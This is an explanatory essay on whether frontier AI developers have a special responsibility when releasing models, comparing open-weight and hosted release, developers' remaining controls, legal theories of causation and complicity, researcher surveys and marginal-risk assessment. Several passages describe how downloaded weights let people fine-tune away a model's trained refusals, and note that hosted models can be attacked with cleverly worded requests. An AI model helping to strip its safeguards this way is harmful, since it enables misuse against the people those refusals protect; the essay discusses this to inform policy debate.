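# Whether developers of frontier AI models have a special responsibility for release, and the debate over open and closed release

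## How models are released and what the developer still controls

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The company that trains one decides who may use it, on what terms, and whether anyone may download it. Researchers, companies and governments have argued over such decisions since at least 2019, when OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version. Frontier models are dual use. For example, one that finds flaws in software can help both engineers who repair them and attackers who exploit them. Advocates of closed release worry about such misuse, while advocates of open release worry more that a handful of companies will control a technology everyone else depends on. Companies on each side also have money at stake. Some sell access to models that only they can run, and others win customers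 or sell computing power when models circulate freely.

Release raises the moral question of whether the developer has a special responsibility, meaning a duty beyond what everyone owes that comes from what it did, knows, controls or has undertaken. The field has no settled answer. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, reported that about half of researchers in natural language processing thought professionals should bear responsibility for later misuse of a system they had released publicly. The answer depends largely on how much control the developer has. A company can hardly have a duty to stop misuse that it can neither see nor interrupt, though it might well have a duty not to put itself in that position.

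### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's input. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its output. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes the weights as the part that defines a model's behaviour and as the product of a very resource-intensive process. Copying the finished file takes almost no resources by comparison.

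A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and users send it requests and receive answers without having access to the weights. The developer can log or refuse requests, close a user's account, and change the model without telling users. Someone who has the weights can run the model on any suitable machine, as often as the hardware allows, without being monitored. They can also keep the same version as long as they like and share copies with others. This control appeals strongly to organizations with confidential records, such as hospitals and banks.

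Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning takes much less data and computing power than the original training. Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models, but only on the developer's servers and terms, whereas someone who has the weights can train the model for any purpose.

That freedom matters because of where the safeguards against misuse are. Some are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse, say, a request for malicious code. Others, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, operate on the server. A person who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, and can fine-tune them away with minimal cost and effort, according to Özcan and colleagues. They add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident while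 adapting it for something harmless, and that standard evaluations often miss the change. Users can also attack hosted models with nothing more than cleverly worded requests, but there the developer at least has a chance to notice and respond.

### The range of release options

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale. Solaiman based the scale on generative systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022, and divided it into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. She wrote her paper at Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public repository for open models.

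A fully closed model stays inside the company. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher both began this way. The public knew about them but could not use them. Outsiders in this position have to rely on examples the developer has picked. Hosted access lets people use the model through a website or an app, as with the image generator Midjourney, which ran through the chat service Discord. Cloud-based access lets other people's software send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), which is how OpenAI first released GPT-3. An API gives researchers and businesses more to work with than a chat window, and the developer can still track users and limit how many requests each one sends.

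In more open releases, the developer lets people download the weights. A fully open release also includes the training data, code and documentation. The research collective EleutherAI released its GPT-J and GPT-Neo models this way, and BigScience, a community of more than 1,000 researchers, did the same with BLOOM.

Developers choose separately who can use a model, which Solaiman calls gating. At the hosted or API level, a developer can restrict access to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI with part of GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and can revoke it later. Gating a download works less well because researchers share files within their circles and the developer cannot track every copy. It slows the spread of the weights but does not secure them.

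Staged release is hard to place on the scale because the developer moves the model along it in steps. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms with outside partners between releases. By the end, anyone could download the largest version.

The developer's remaining powers change along the scale roughly as follows.

| Release option | Watch use | Ban a user | Patch the model | Withdraw it |
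|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Yes, among its own staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted access on its servers | Yes, with fewer users to watch | Yes, and it can turn applicants away | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
| Public hosted or API access | Yes, at a much larger scale | Yes, though people share accounts | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | No, once the model runs elsewhere | No | Only by publishing a new version, which holders can ignore | No, it can only take down its own copy |
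| Weights with data and code | No, once the model runs elsewhere | No | As above, and outsiders can build their own versions | No |

A developer loses the most control when it lets people download a model, because it can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. Publishing the data and code as well gives outsiders far more to study and reduces the developer's control only a little further. However, Solaiman warns that people can repurpose training code and technical details to build harmful systems.

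### Why open release cannot be undone

A developer that starts with closed release can open the model later, but in practice it cannot close a model once the weights are public, because people can copy and redistribute them indefinitely. If the developer discovers a dangerous capability a month after release, it cannot recall those copies. It can delete its own download page, publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but those who want the dangerous capability are the least likely to do so.

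In October 2026, the French company Mistral offered its flagship model, Mistral Large 4, as a hosted preview, trained it for three more weeks, and then published the weights of the improved version. By the company's own measurements, the model refused 95% of malicious requests about cyberattacks in the preview and about 97% at publication. The gain is small, but if Mistral had published the weights first, it could not have made users adopt the improved version.

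Closed release is reversible only while the developer keeps the model's weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Solaiman recounts that someone leaked them 12 days into the hosted stage. A developer can stop a hosted model from producing more text, code or images, but it cannot recall what users have already made.

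With open release, a developer has to exercise most of its control before publication. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights in November 2026. According to company figures reported in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the published model solves 81% of the problems in a test called xdev-bench-hard, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction, so it keeps a good deal of skill. Anyone with the weights could also try to train the missing skill back in, and the company's figures don't show how much work that would take.

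The licence is the only form of control that formally survives publication. Özcan and colleagues doubt its strength, citing allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro requires a separate agreement from any company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year. It also requires the largest products to display the model's name. Mistral requires a commercial licence from anyone who wants to offer Large 4 as a service, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Conditions like these protect the developer's income from hosting. They can bind an identifiable company but are unlikely to deter an anonymous criminal.

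### Open weights, open source and usable access

Companies often call models with downloadable weights "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. In software, open source means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code under a standard licence. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, has issued a similarly comprehensive one for AI, as Özcan and colleagues explain. Most open releases of advanced models leave out the training data or part of the code, so outsiders can run and alter the models but cannot rebuild them and have no full record of what went into them.

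The distinction matters to the argument about responsibility because the benefits and risks of openness depend on different components. Someone who has only the weights can remove a model's safeguards but can't independently reproduce the model without the data and code. A company that publishes only the weights therefore gives up its control over misuse while providing just part of the transparency that people associate with open source. When the concern is misuse, a release counts as open if the weights are published, whatever else comes with them.

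Running a model also takes more than its published weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the availability of a component from access to it, and divides access into resources, technical usability and usefulness for the task. Its example for resources is Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. The weights fill 810 gigabytes of memory in their original format, or 405 in a compressed format that uses one byte per parameter. An Nvidia H100, a processor common in AI data centres, holds 80 gigabytes and cost roughly $25,000. According to the paper, the compressed version needs at least eight H100s, and the original version needs at least twelve to handle the longest inputs it can accept. The processors would therefore cost between $200,000 and $300,000, not including servers. The paper's figure for DeepSeek v3, an open Chinese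 model, is $256,000.

The newest models differ widely in how much hardware they need. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta adapted its Muse Spark Open to run on two linked Apple desktop computers with up to a terabyte of combined memory. Small models that developers have trained to imitate larger ones can run on a single personal computer, but they are less capable than the larger ones.

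A user does not need to own the hardware. She can rent it by the hour or use a company that hosts open models; Mint lists seven for Muse Spark Open. A host can monitor and ban its customers, much as a closed developer can, but the host decides whether to do so, and a banned customer can try another host or rent machines herself. The costs probably hold back a lone amateur or a poorly funded university group more than a state or a well-organised criminal business.

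### Which developers publish weights in December 2026

Moonshot is the clearest example of a company that publishes the weights of its best model. It offered K3.1 Pro through its own services on 23 October and promised in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they were released. Mistral has done the same with Large 4. The Chinese company DeepSeek also publishes weights, and Mistral counts DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash among the leading open models.

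Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has become harder to classify as open or closed. It published the weights of GLM-5.3 about two weeks after announcing the model, then launched its successor, GLM-5.4, in November to paying subscribers only. The company says it will publish the new weights after it finishes strengthening the model's safety, but it gave no date at launch. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* interprets the delay as a way to charge for access, with safety as the official reason. Until the weights are published, outsiders cannot tell whether the delay is for safety or revenue.

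Meta released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, in August and the much larger Muse Spark Open on 15 October, but it offers its strongest models, the Muse Wonder line, only through its own services. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because others would run it outside those services, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). On 1 December, Amazon introduced Ergo, its first internally developed open-weight model, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. The licence permits commercial use and modification, subject to an acceptable-use policy. Amazon also rents out servers on which customers can run Ergo, and the executive in charge told CNBC that those customers wanted American open models, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026).

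OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, only through hosted services. Google also keeps Gemini 4 Argon closed, but it publishes the weights of smaller models under the name Gemma. The label "closed" is therefore often more accurate for a company's best model than for the company as a whole.

The measured gap between open and closed models depends on who runs the test. In Moonshot's published results for a coding test called Terminal-Bench 4.0, its open model K3.1 Pro scores 65.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. According to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, Amazon's open model Ergo beats K3.1 Pro on Amazon's internal software engineering test but loses to both Astra and Opus 5.5. That ranking puts K3.1 Pro behind Astra. Each company chose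 its own test and ran it. Both compare their models, whose weights anyone can now download, with the best closed ones.

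## The argument that developers have a special responsibility

Everyone has a duty not to injure others and to take ordinary care. A special responsibility is a further duty that only some people or organizations have. Any adult at a swimming pool must avoid harming the swimmers, for example, but only the lifeguard has to watch the water. People who ascribe a special responsibility to frontier developers think a company about to release a powerful model must take more care over what others will do with it than someone with no particular connection to the model would have to.

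The word "responsible" has several senses, and an argument can go wrong by switching between them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four in his 1967 essay "Varieties of Responsibility", illustrating them with a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship.

- Causal responsibility means having brought something about. The captain claimed that winter storms were responsible for the wreck.
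- Role-responsibility means having the duties that come with a position. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew.
- Liability-responsibility means that others may punish, charge or blame someone for what happened. The courts held the captain responsible for his negligence and for the losses.
- Capacity-responsibility means being able to understand and control one's own conduct. Despite rumours that the captain was insane, doctors considered him responsible for his actions.

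A special responsibility for release is closest to role-responsibility, because it concerns what a company should do beforehand. Whether a developer has fulfilled it doesn't depend on whether someone later uses the model to cause harm. Liability comes afterwards and has further conditions. In law, it very often depends on proof that a specific action caused a specific harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law*.

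*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI and divides role-responsibility into tasks, moral duties and legal duties. In this scheme, an AI system can have tasks but no duties, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. A company can give its model the task of refusing requests for malicious code, but the duty to prevent misuse stays with the company.

Gardner (2008) criticizes Hart's scheme in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, arguing that Hart paid too much attention to blame. For Gardner, the basic kind of responsibility is the ability to answer for one's actions by justifying or excusing them. In this sense, a developer can owe the public an explanation of a release even when nobody has grounds to punish the developer.

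### Four possible grounds

A developer might have a special responsibility because it created the hazard, knows the most about it, controls access, or profits. These reasons usually apply together, so it is hard to tell which matter. In the following cases, only some of them apply.

| Agent | Built the model | Knows the danger | Controls access | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer before release | Yes | Yes, if it has tested the model | Yes | Usually |
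| Developer after a leak | Yes | Yes, if it has tested the model | Only on its own servers | Usually |
| Hosting site | No | Only in part | Over its own copy | Sometimes |
| Thief with the weights | No | Perhaps not | Over the stolen copy | Not yet |
| Outside evaluator | No | Yes | No | Only a fee |
| Passive investor | No | No | No | Yes |

Someone who creates a danger should do something about it, even if he did nothing wrong at the start. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. Britain's House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had not done what he could to deal with a fire he had started by accident. Stability AI was in a partly similar position after Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, since it had built the model but could not recall the copies. A developer in that position can still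 warn people about likely misuse and help others detect it. Creating a model therefore supports a duty to limit the damage by whatever means remain, but not a duty to restrict access once the developer can no longer do so.

An outside evaluator who discovers that a model can carry out a dangerous attack should tell the developer. If the developer ignores her and the danger is grave, she may have to tell the government as well. Her knowledge gives her a duty to warn, and the developer has a greater responsibility only because it also has the power to act on what it knows. Solaiman thinks developers are likely to understand their systems best, but adds that judging the effects on society takes a range of expertise that one organisation rarely has. The responsibility can't rest only on what a developer actually knows, because a company could then avoid it by not testing its model. It must also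 depend on what the company would have learned from reasonable tests.

A site that hosts other people's models has control over them without having created them. *Responsibility follows control* (2026), an essay by the founder of Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, notes that such a site decides what information to display about a model's origin, what security checks to run on files, and what restrictions to place on access. If someone showed the site that one of its models was unusually helpful for building weapons, the fact that it had not trained the model would hardly excuse the site from acting. Its duty is smaller than the developer's, because it knows less and because others may already have copies by the time it acts.

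Control over a model's weights matters even when the person who has it did not build the model. Suppose a thief has the only copy of the weights outside the company. He may not understand the model, but he clearly ought not to publish the weights. This duty does not depend on the theft, since a technician who found the same weights on a drive that somebody had left behind would have it too. Anyone should avoid causing a disaster when doing so takes little sacrifice. Control makes that general duty special because only the person who has control is in a position to carry it out.

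Profit is the weakest ground for a special responsibility. A pensioner whose fund owns shares in an AI company gains from its releases without knowing about them or having any say in them. At most she might owe some of her gains to the people the company harms. An investor with a seat on the board owes more because of his control over the company. A charity that published dangerous weights for nothing would also be as responsible as a company that did so for money. But a company that earns money from a model can less easily complain about the cost of precautions, and the public has reason to distrust its judgement that a profitable release is safe.

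A company can also take on duties by publishing a safety policy, since the public may hold it to its promises. But the general argument cannot depend on promises, because a company could then avoid responsibility by making none. It rests mainly on the developer's position just before release, when the developer has created the model, knows about it and controls it.

### The argument in five premises

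The argument for a special responsibility runs as follows.

1. Building the model creates a capacity for serious harm that others would lack.
2. The developer can foresee misuse.
3. The developer can reduce the harm by limiting access.
4. Limiting access does not cost more than it saves.
5. An agent of whom all this is true owes more care than a bystander.

If all five are true, a frontier developer owes more care over release than a bystander does. This conclusion is fairly modest, because it leaves open how much more care the developer owes and whether anyone should punish a developer that fails to take that care.

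The first four premises can be true of one model and false of another. Premise 1 is doubtful if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model. Premise 2 depends on what developers know. Premise 3 is doubtful if people who want to misuse the model can easily get around the restrictions, and premise 4 is doubtful if openness helps researchers and defenders more than it helps criminals. Premise 5 is a moral principle that a person could reject while accepting all the facts.

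### Whether developers can foresee misuse

How far premise 2 holds depends on how specific the forecast has to be. A company can predict that some users will try to use its model for crimes such as breaking into a hospital's records, but not which person will target which hospital. Developers' conduct shows that they do make the general prediction. Moonshot had cyberattacks in mind when it removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, as did Mistral when it tested Large 4's refusals.

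Researchers could name likely misuses before the current models existed. In *Thorny Roses* (2023), Kaffee, Arora and colleagues report a survey of people who worked in natural language processing, the field that produced language models. Between April and June 2022, they asked participants to list harmful uses for the tasks they worked on and to rate each task's vulnerability to misuse from 1 to 5. The answers included political manipulation, surveillance, fraud, censorship and military use. Average ratings ranged from 2.7 for searching and mining text to 4.3 for practical applications, and text generation scored 3.8.

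Of the survey's 256 participants, only 48 completed it, most of them academics and nearly all in Europe or North America. People who already worried about misuse may also have been more likely to finish. Even so, the answers suggest that specialists, when asked, can describe how their work could be misused.

In the same survey, 77% of respondents called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always, and 31.8% took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. When a developer has failed to foresee a common kind of misuse, the most likely reason may be that it did not look, and a company with a large research staff has little excuse for that.

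Fine-tuning makes a model's risks harder to foresee. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that people who adapt a published model or connect it to other systems can change its behaviour in ways nobody can test in advance. But a developer knows that people will adapt the model, and it can fine-tune a copy for harmful purposes itself to see how dangerous the result is. The paper argues that risk assessments should cover such changes. Testing a fine-tuned copy won't reveal everything, but it reveals more than testing the unaltered model.

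Premise 2 is also too easy to satisfy if it requires only a general expectation of misuse. The maker of a word processor knows that somebody will write a blackmail letter with it, so the premise would apply to every useful tool and would not distinguish frontier models. A better version requires the developer to foresee a serious harm, understand how the model would make that harm easier to cause, and think it reasonably likely that someone will try. That version is plausible for cyberattacks, which several developers already test for. It is often false of a small laboratory with a weak model, and of misuses that nobody in the field has yet thought of.

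### The free and deliberate wrongdoer

The main objection to premise 5 is that only the person who misuses a model is responsible for the misuse. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, knowing that criminals will want them. A man downloads them, trains away the refusals, and uses the model to extort money from a clinic. He is a sane adult who understood what he was doing, and nobody pressured him. On this view, the company is not responsible for the extortion, because it only made available something that he chose to misuse.

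Hart and Tony Honoré supplied the theory behind this objection in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Every harm has many preconditions, but people do not regard them all as causes. When they trace a harm backwards, they usually stop at a free and deliberate human act intended to cause it, and treat whatever made the act possible as background. Lawyers call an act that breaks the chain of causation in this way a *novus actus interveniens* ("new intervening act").

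The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams built a stricter doctrine on this idea. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the English criminal courts, sets out his doctrine and criticises it. On Williams's view, responsibility passes to the last person who acts with a sound mind, full knowledge and no pressure from the earlier person. He accepted that scientists can study human behaviour as the effect of outside influences, but his doctrine was about whom to hold responsible.

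The House of Lords cited Williams's article and Hart and Honoré's book in *Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The judges quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man had made a voluntary and informed decision to inject.

The argument against premise 5 is that the misuser's decision causes the harm, so the developer does not. An agent that did not cause a harm is not morally responsible for it, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* likewise treats causal responsibility as a necessary condition of moral responsibility. The developer is therefore no more responsible for the harm than a bystander, and has no reason to take more care than one.

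The objection has moral force because it treats adults as responsible for what they do. If suppliers had to answer for their customers' crimes, they would have good reason to watch and restrict everybody, including the great majority who do nothing wrong. Programmers would also be more reluctant to share their work. *Responsibility follows control* gives the example of a fraudster who builds a website with Drupal. The fraudster is responsible for the site, and the volunteers who wrote Drupal are not responsible merely because he used it.

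The objection, however, applies only to deliberate misuse. A developer cannot rely on it when a business accidentally weakens a model's safety training or a user follows dangerous advice in good faith, because neither has made an informed decision to hurt anyone.

More importantly, the last step of the reasoning does not follow. Premise 5 is about the care a developer owes before any harm occurs, which is a separate question from whether the developer caused the harm. A duty of care can include guarding against people who act freely. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator went out and left a client's house unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole her jewellery. Although the thief acted freely, the decorator had to pay, because his duty was to keep thieves out. Hart and Honoré recognised cases like this, in which a person is responsible for giving someone else the opportunity to do harm.

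A developer has no agreement with the public like the one between the decorator and his client, so the case cannot prove that the developer has a similar duty. It does show that where such a duty exists, another person's free choice to do wrong does not remove it. The developer's duty must therefore come from creating the hazard, knowing about it and controlling access to it.

### Foreseeable misuse

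One reply to the objection is that courts apply the rule about free and deliberate acts inconsistently, and often ask instead whether the later act was foreseeable. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses *Roberts*, in which a woman jumped from a moving car to escape a man's advances, and *Blaue*, in which a stabbed woman refused a blood transfusion because of her religion. In both cases the court held the attacker responsible for the result. In another case, a gunman used a hostage as a shield, and a police officer firing at him killed her. The gunman was criminally responsible for her death, although the officer's conduct was voluntary and blameworthy enough to support a civil claim.

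These cases support the argument for developers' responsibility less than they seem to. In each, the defendant attacked or threatened somebody and forced other people to react. A developer puts no such pressure on the extortionist, who could have chosen not to use the model. In this respect the developer is more like Kennedy, who supplied the heroin and let the other man decide whether to take it.

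Foreseeability is also an uncertain test. In *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over her former lover while he slept, and after long and extreme suffering he obtained euthanasia in Belgium. The Court of Appeal told the trial judge to ask the jury whether it had been reasonably foreseeable that he would take his own life. On the article's reading, the court expected the jury to say yes. The jury convicted her of causing grievous bodily harm with intent, but not of murder. If a jury can disagree with senior judges about whether one man's reaction to an attack was foreseeable, juries and judges may well also disagree about what a model's many users could be expected to do with it.

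A more useful principle comes from *Hughes*, a decision of the UK Supreme Court. On the article's reading, a person who breaks a rule is responsible for a resulting harm only if the conduct created the kind of risk that the rule exists to prevent. Suppose a developer finds that its model is very good at cyberattacks but publishes the weights anyway, and someone uses them for a cyberattack. Care over the release should have prevented that kind of harm. If someone instead uses the model to forge a will, the developer's carelessness about cyberattacks doesn't make it responsible for the forgery. The principle therefore allows developers to be held responsible for foreseeable misuse without making them responsible for every harm involving their models.

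### Complicity

A person can share responsibility for a crime that someone else freely commits. Lawyers have long treated accomplices this way, and Williams needed such a rule because, under his doctrine, accomplices have no causal link to the crime. He limited the rule to people who aid, encourage or procure the offence. Philosophers have offered broader accounts of complicity, but they disagree about whether an accomplice must share the wrongdoer's aims.

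Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), bases accountability on the intention to take part in what a group does. He discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. Each crew still intended to take part in the raid, so Kutz holds its members accountable for what the crews did together. A developer that releases a general-purpose model does not intend to take part in anyone's fraud, so his principle rarely makes it complicit in misuse. The principle has more bearing on people inside the company, since an engineer who knowingly helps with a reckless release cannot excuse herself by saying it would have gone ahead without her.

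Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin set a lower bar in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), where a person can be complicit by knowingly contributing to a wrong without wanting it to happen. How much blame he deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how much he knew, how freely he acted, how much his contribution mattered and how far he shared the wrongdoer's purpose. They also think good reasons can justify complicity. One of their cases is the camps for Rwandan refugees in 1994, where men who had carried out the genocide took control of much of the aid. An aid agency that stayed contributed to something terrible but could reasonably decide that feeding the refugees mattered more.

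On this account, most releases involve only slight complicity. The developer knows that some crime will follow, but not which crime or who will commit it, and its contribution is small if criminals have other tools that work as well. But if a test shows that the model can do something dangerous that existing tools cannot, a developer that then publishes the weights knows what it is contributing to, and its contribution matters a great deal. It would need a justification as serious as the aid agencies had.

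### Responsibility without division

One can reject Williams's doctrine that responsibility passes from one person to the next, so that the misuser's share replaces the developer's. *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2012) discusses "The Rules", a set of principles that a group of computing specialists began drafting in 2010. More than 50 people from nine countries had signed them by the time of the paper. Under Rule 1, the people who design, develop or deploy a computing artefact are morally responsible for its foreseeable effects, together with those who knowingly use it. Under Rule 2, this shared responsibility is "not a zero-sum game". Nobody's responsibility shrinks merely because more people become involved, and each person answers for the effects they could reasonably foresee.

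By these rules, the extortionist is fully responsible for the extortion, and the developer is still responsible for releasing the model carelessly. This fits how people ordinarily judge a night watchman who sleeps through a burglary: they blame both him and the burglar, and neither one's fault excuses the other. The idea also deals with what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a system that each can blame somebody else.

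The Rules are a declaration for people to sign, however, and a follower of Williams could decline to sign it. Grodzinsky and colleagues, who signed the Rules, use them to examine trust between developers, users and society rather than to refute Williams's doctrine. The Rules also do not settle how much each person has to do. A developer and a hosting site might both be responsible for the same model and still disagree about which of them should have tested it.

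*Responsibility follows control* offers a way to settle such disputes by holding each party responsible for the decisions it controls: the developer for training, testing and release, the company that builds a product for the data and tools it connects to the model, and the user for deliberate misuse. Its writer firmly supports open weights and co-founded Acquia, a company whose business grew out of open-source software. He objects that the debate often treats release as the only decision that matters. Yet he grants that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control, so he accepts that developers have a special responsibility in the most serious cases.

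A developer also chooses whether to give up its control. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* similarly argues that if software agents that learn come into use with nobody who can fairly be held responsible for them, it will be because people chose to release them that way. By the same reasoning, a company that publishes a model's weights cannot claim that it owed no care at release because it would later lack control.

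Premise 5 is therefore sound if it concerns care before release. The objection from free wrongdoing gives developers a good defence against being blamed for every crime someone commits with their models, but it does not excuse them from considering what those crimes might be while they can still do something about them.

### What researchers in the field think

Solaiman's claim that about half of NLP researchers held professionals responsible for misuse comes from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022). In May and June 2022, they asked researchers whether it is "unethical to build and publicly release a system" that people can easily use in harmful ways. Of those who took a side, 59% agreed at least weakly, a less even split than Solaiman reports. Respondents guessed, on average, that 57% of their colleagues would agree. Women agreed much more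 often (74%) than men (53%).

The figures cover 327 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main publications in the previous three years, about 5% of those who met that condition. The sample was not random. More than a third of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter, and 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's professional association. A random sample of this size would have had a margin of error of about five percentage points, small enough to rule out an even split.

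Michael and colleagues admit that their question was vague, since the answer depends on how easy the misuse is and on how the developer releases the system. The question also covers building and releasing together, so the answers don't show what people think of a company that builds a dangerous model and keeps it closed. And the question was whether the release is wrong, so a researcher could say yes and still think that only the criminal is responsible for the crime. The result therefore supports a duty of care more than it supports liability for misuse.

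Only 41% of respondents thought governments should regulate the development and use of NLP systems. At least some must have regarded careless release as unethical without wanting the state to police it. All respondents answered before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and their opinions may have changed since. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote cannot resolve such questions.

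### What the duty would require

A developer's minimum duty would be to assess the danger. The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics already asks members to consider whether people will use the results of their work in socially responsible ways. For frontier models, Seger and colleagues recommend the more demanding step of testing rigorously for dangerous capabilities, including those that someone could add or restore by fine-tuning. This part of the duty does not depend on all five premises, because a developer has to investigate before it can know whether the model would add to the danger or whether restrictions would help. The effort should match the model's likely capabilities, since a student who adapts a small model cannot run the tests that a large company can.

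Next, the developer should carefully compare open release with alternatives such as staged release or special access for researchers and auditors, and judge the benefits as seriously as the risks. It should also be able to give its reasons. Gardner's idea of responsibility as answerability is helpful here, because a company can explain a decision to the public even if no court will ever examine it. Under Rule 5 of The Rules, the developer must not deceive users about the foreseeable effects. A company that stands to profit would be more convincing if outsiders could check its findings. These demands do not rule out publishing the weights.

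Restricting access is the most demanding duty the argument could place on developers, and it follows only if every step of the argument holds. The argument gives a developer no duty to restrict access if an equally dangerous model is already public, or if the restrictions would do more harm than good. Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that some highly capable models likely to appear soon would be too risky to release openly, at least initially.

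*Responsibility follows control* sets a higher bar for a government that wants to block a release. The government would need clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Making ordinary fraud easier would not be enough. As of July 2026, the writer had seen no public evidence that any open model had crossed that line, though he expected one eventually would. His test applies to governments because they would be overriding someone else's choice. A company that holds back its own model coerces nobody, so it could reasonably act on weaker evidence.

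A duty to restrict release may also be temporary. Seger and colleagues expect that some models will become safe to release openly as safeguards improve and society becomes better able to withstand misuse. A developer that keeps its weights private for safety should therefore review that decision periodically and say what would have to change before it published them.

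## Whether withholding a model changes what happens

Critics of withholding a dangerous model often argue that it is pointless because someone else will soon publish one just as capable. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this view of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected users because of its hacking capabilities. According to Uren, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer believe that anyone can keep such capabilities out of the wrong hands. Supporters of open weights add that honest people will need the same models to defend themselves, an argument the blogger Scott Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

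If the objection is right about a particular model, two premises of the argument for a special responsibility fail, because the model does not create a capacity that others would lack and the developer cannot reduce the harm by limiting access.

### Marginal risk

Whether a release makes a difference depends on what people could do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define marginal risk as the danger open models add beyond that from closed models and older technology. They propose six steps for assessing it and apply them to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software.

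1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Lone hackers, small groups and states might all use a model to look for flaws.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws, and they need only one that works, while defenders have to guard against all of them.
3. Establish the existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers, run the same tools on their own code and pay outsiders to report flaws.
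4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model this way. They also doubted that closed developers could stop it, since an attacker's search for flaws looks much like a defender's.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Defenders could use models too, and Google had already built one into a service that explains malicious software.
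6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

Researchers who judged the marginal risk of open models to be low in another area reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such fakes possible, but a person with no skill can produce them on a laptop with an open image model fine-tuned on a particular woman's face. These images had already harmed people, and the defences against them were weak. A policy brief by some of the same researchers, summarised in AI as Normal Technology's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, recommended acting against the websites that spread such material. One site, CivitAI, had let users offer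 rewards for the best model of a real person.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. A study could be incomplete without being wrong. For example, it might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses but not check whether the same information is on the internet. Several of the paper's authors worked for companies with an interest in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, although they wrote in a personal capacity.

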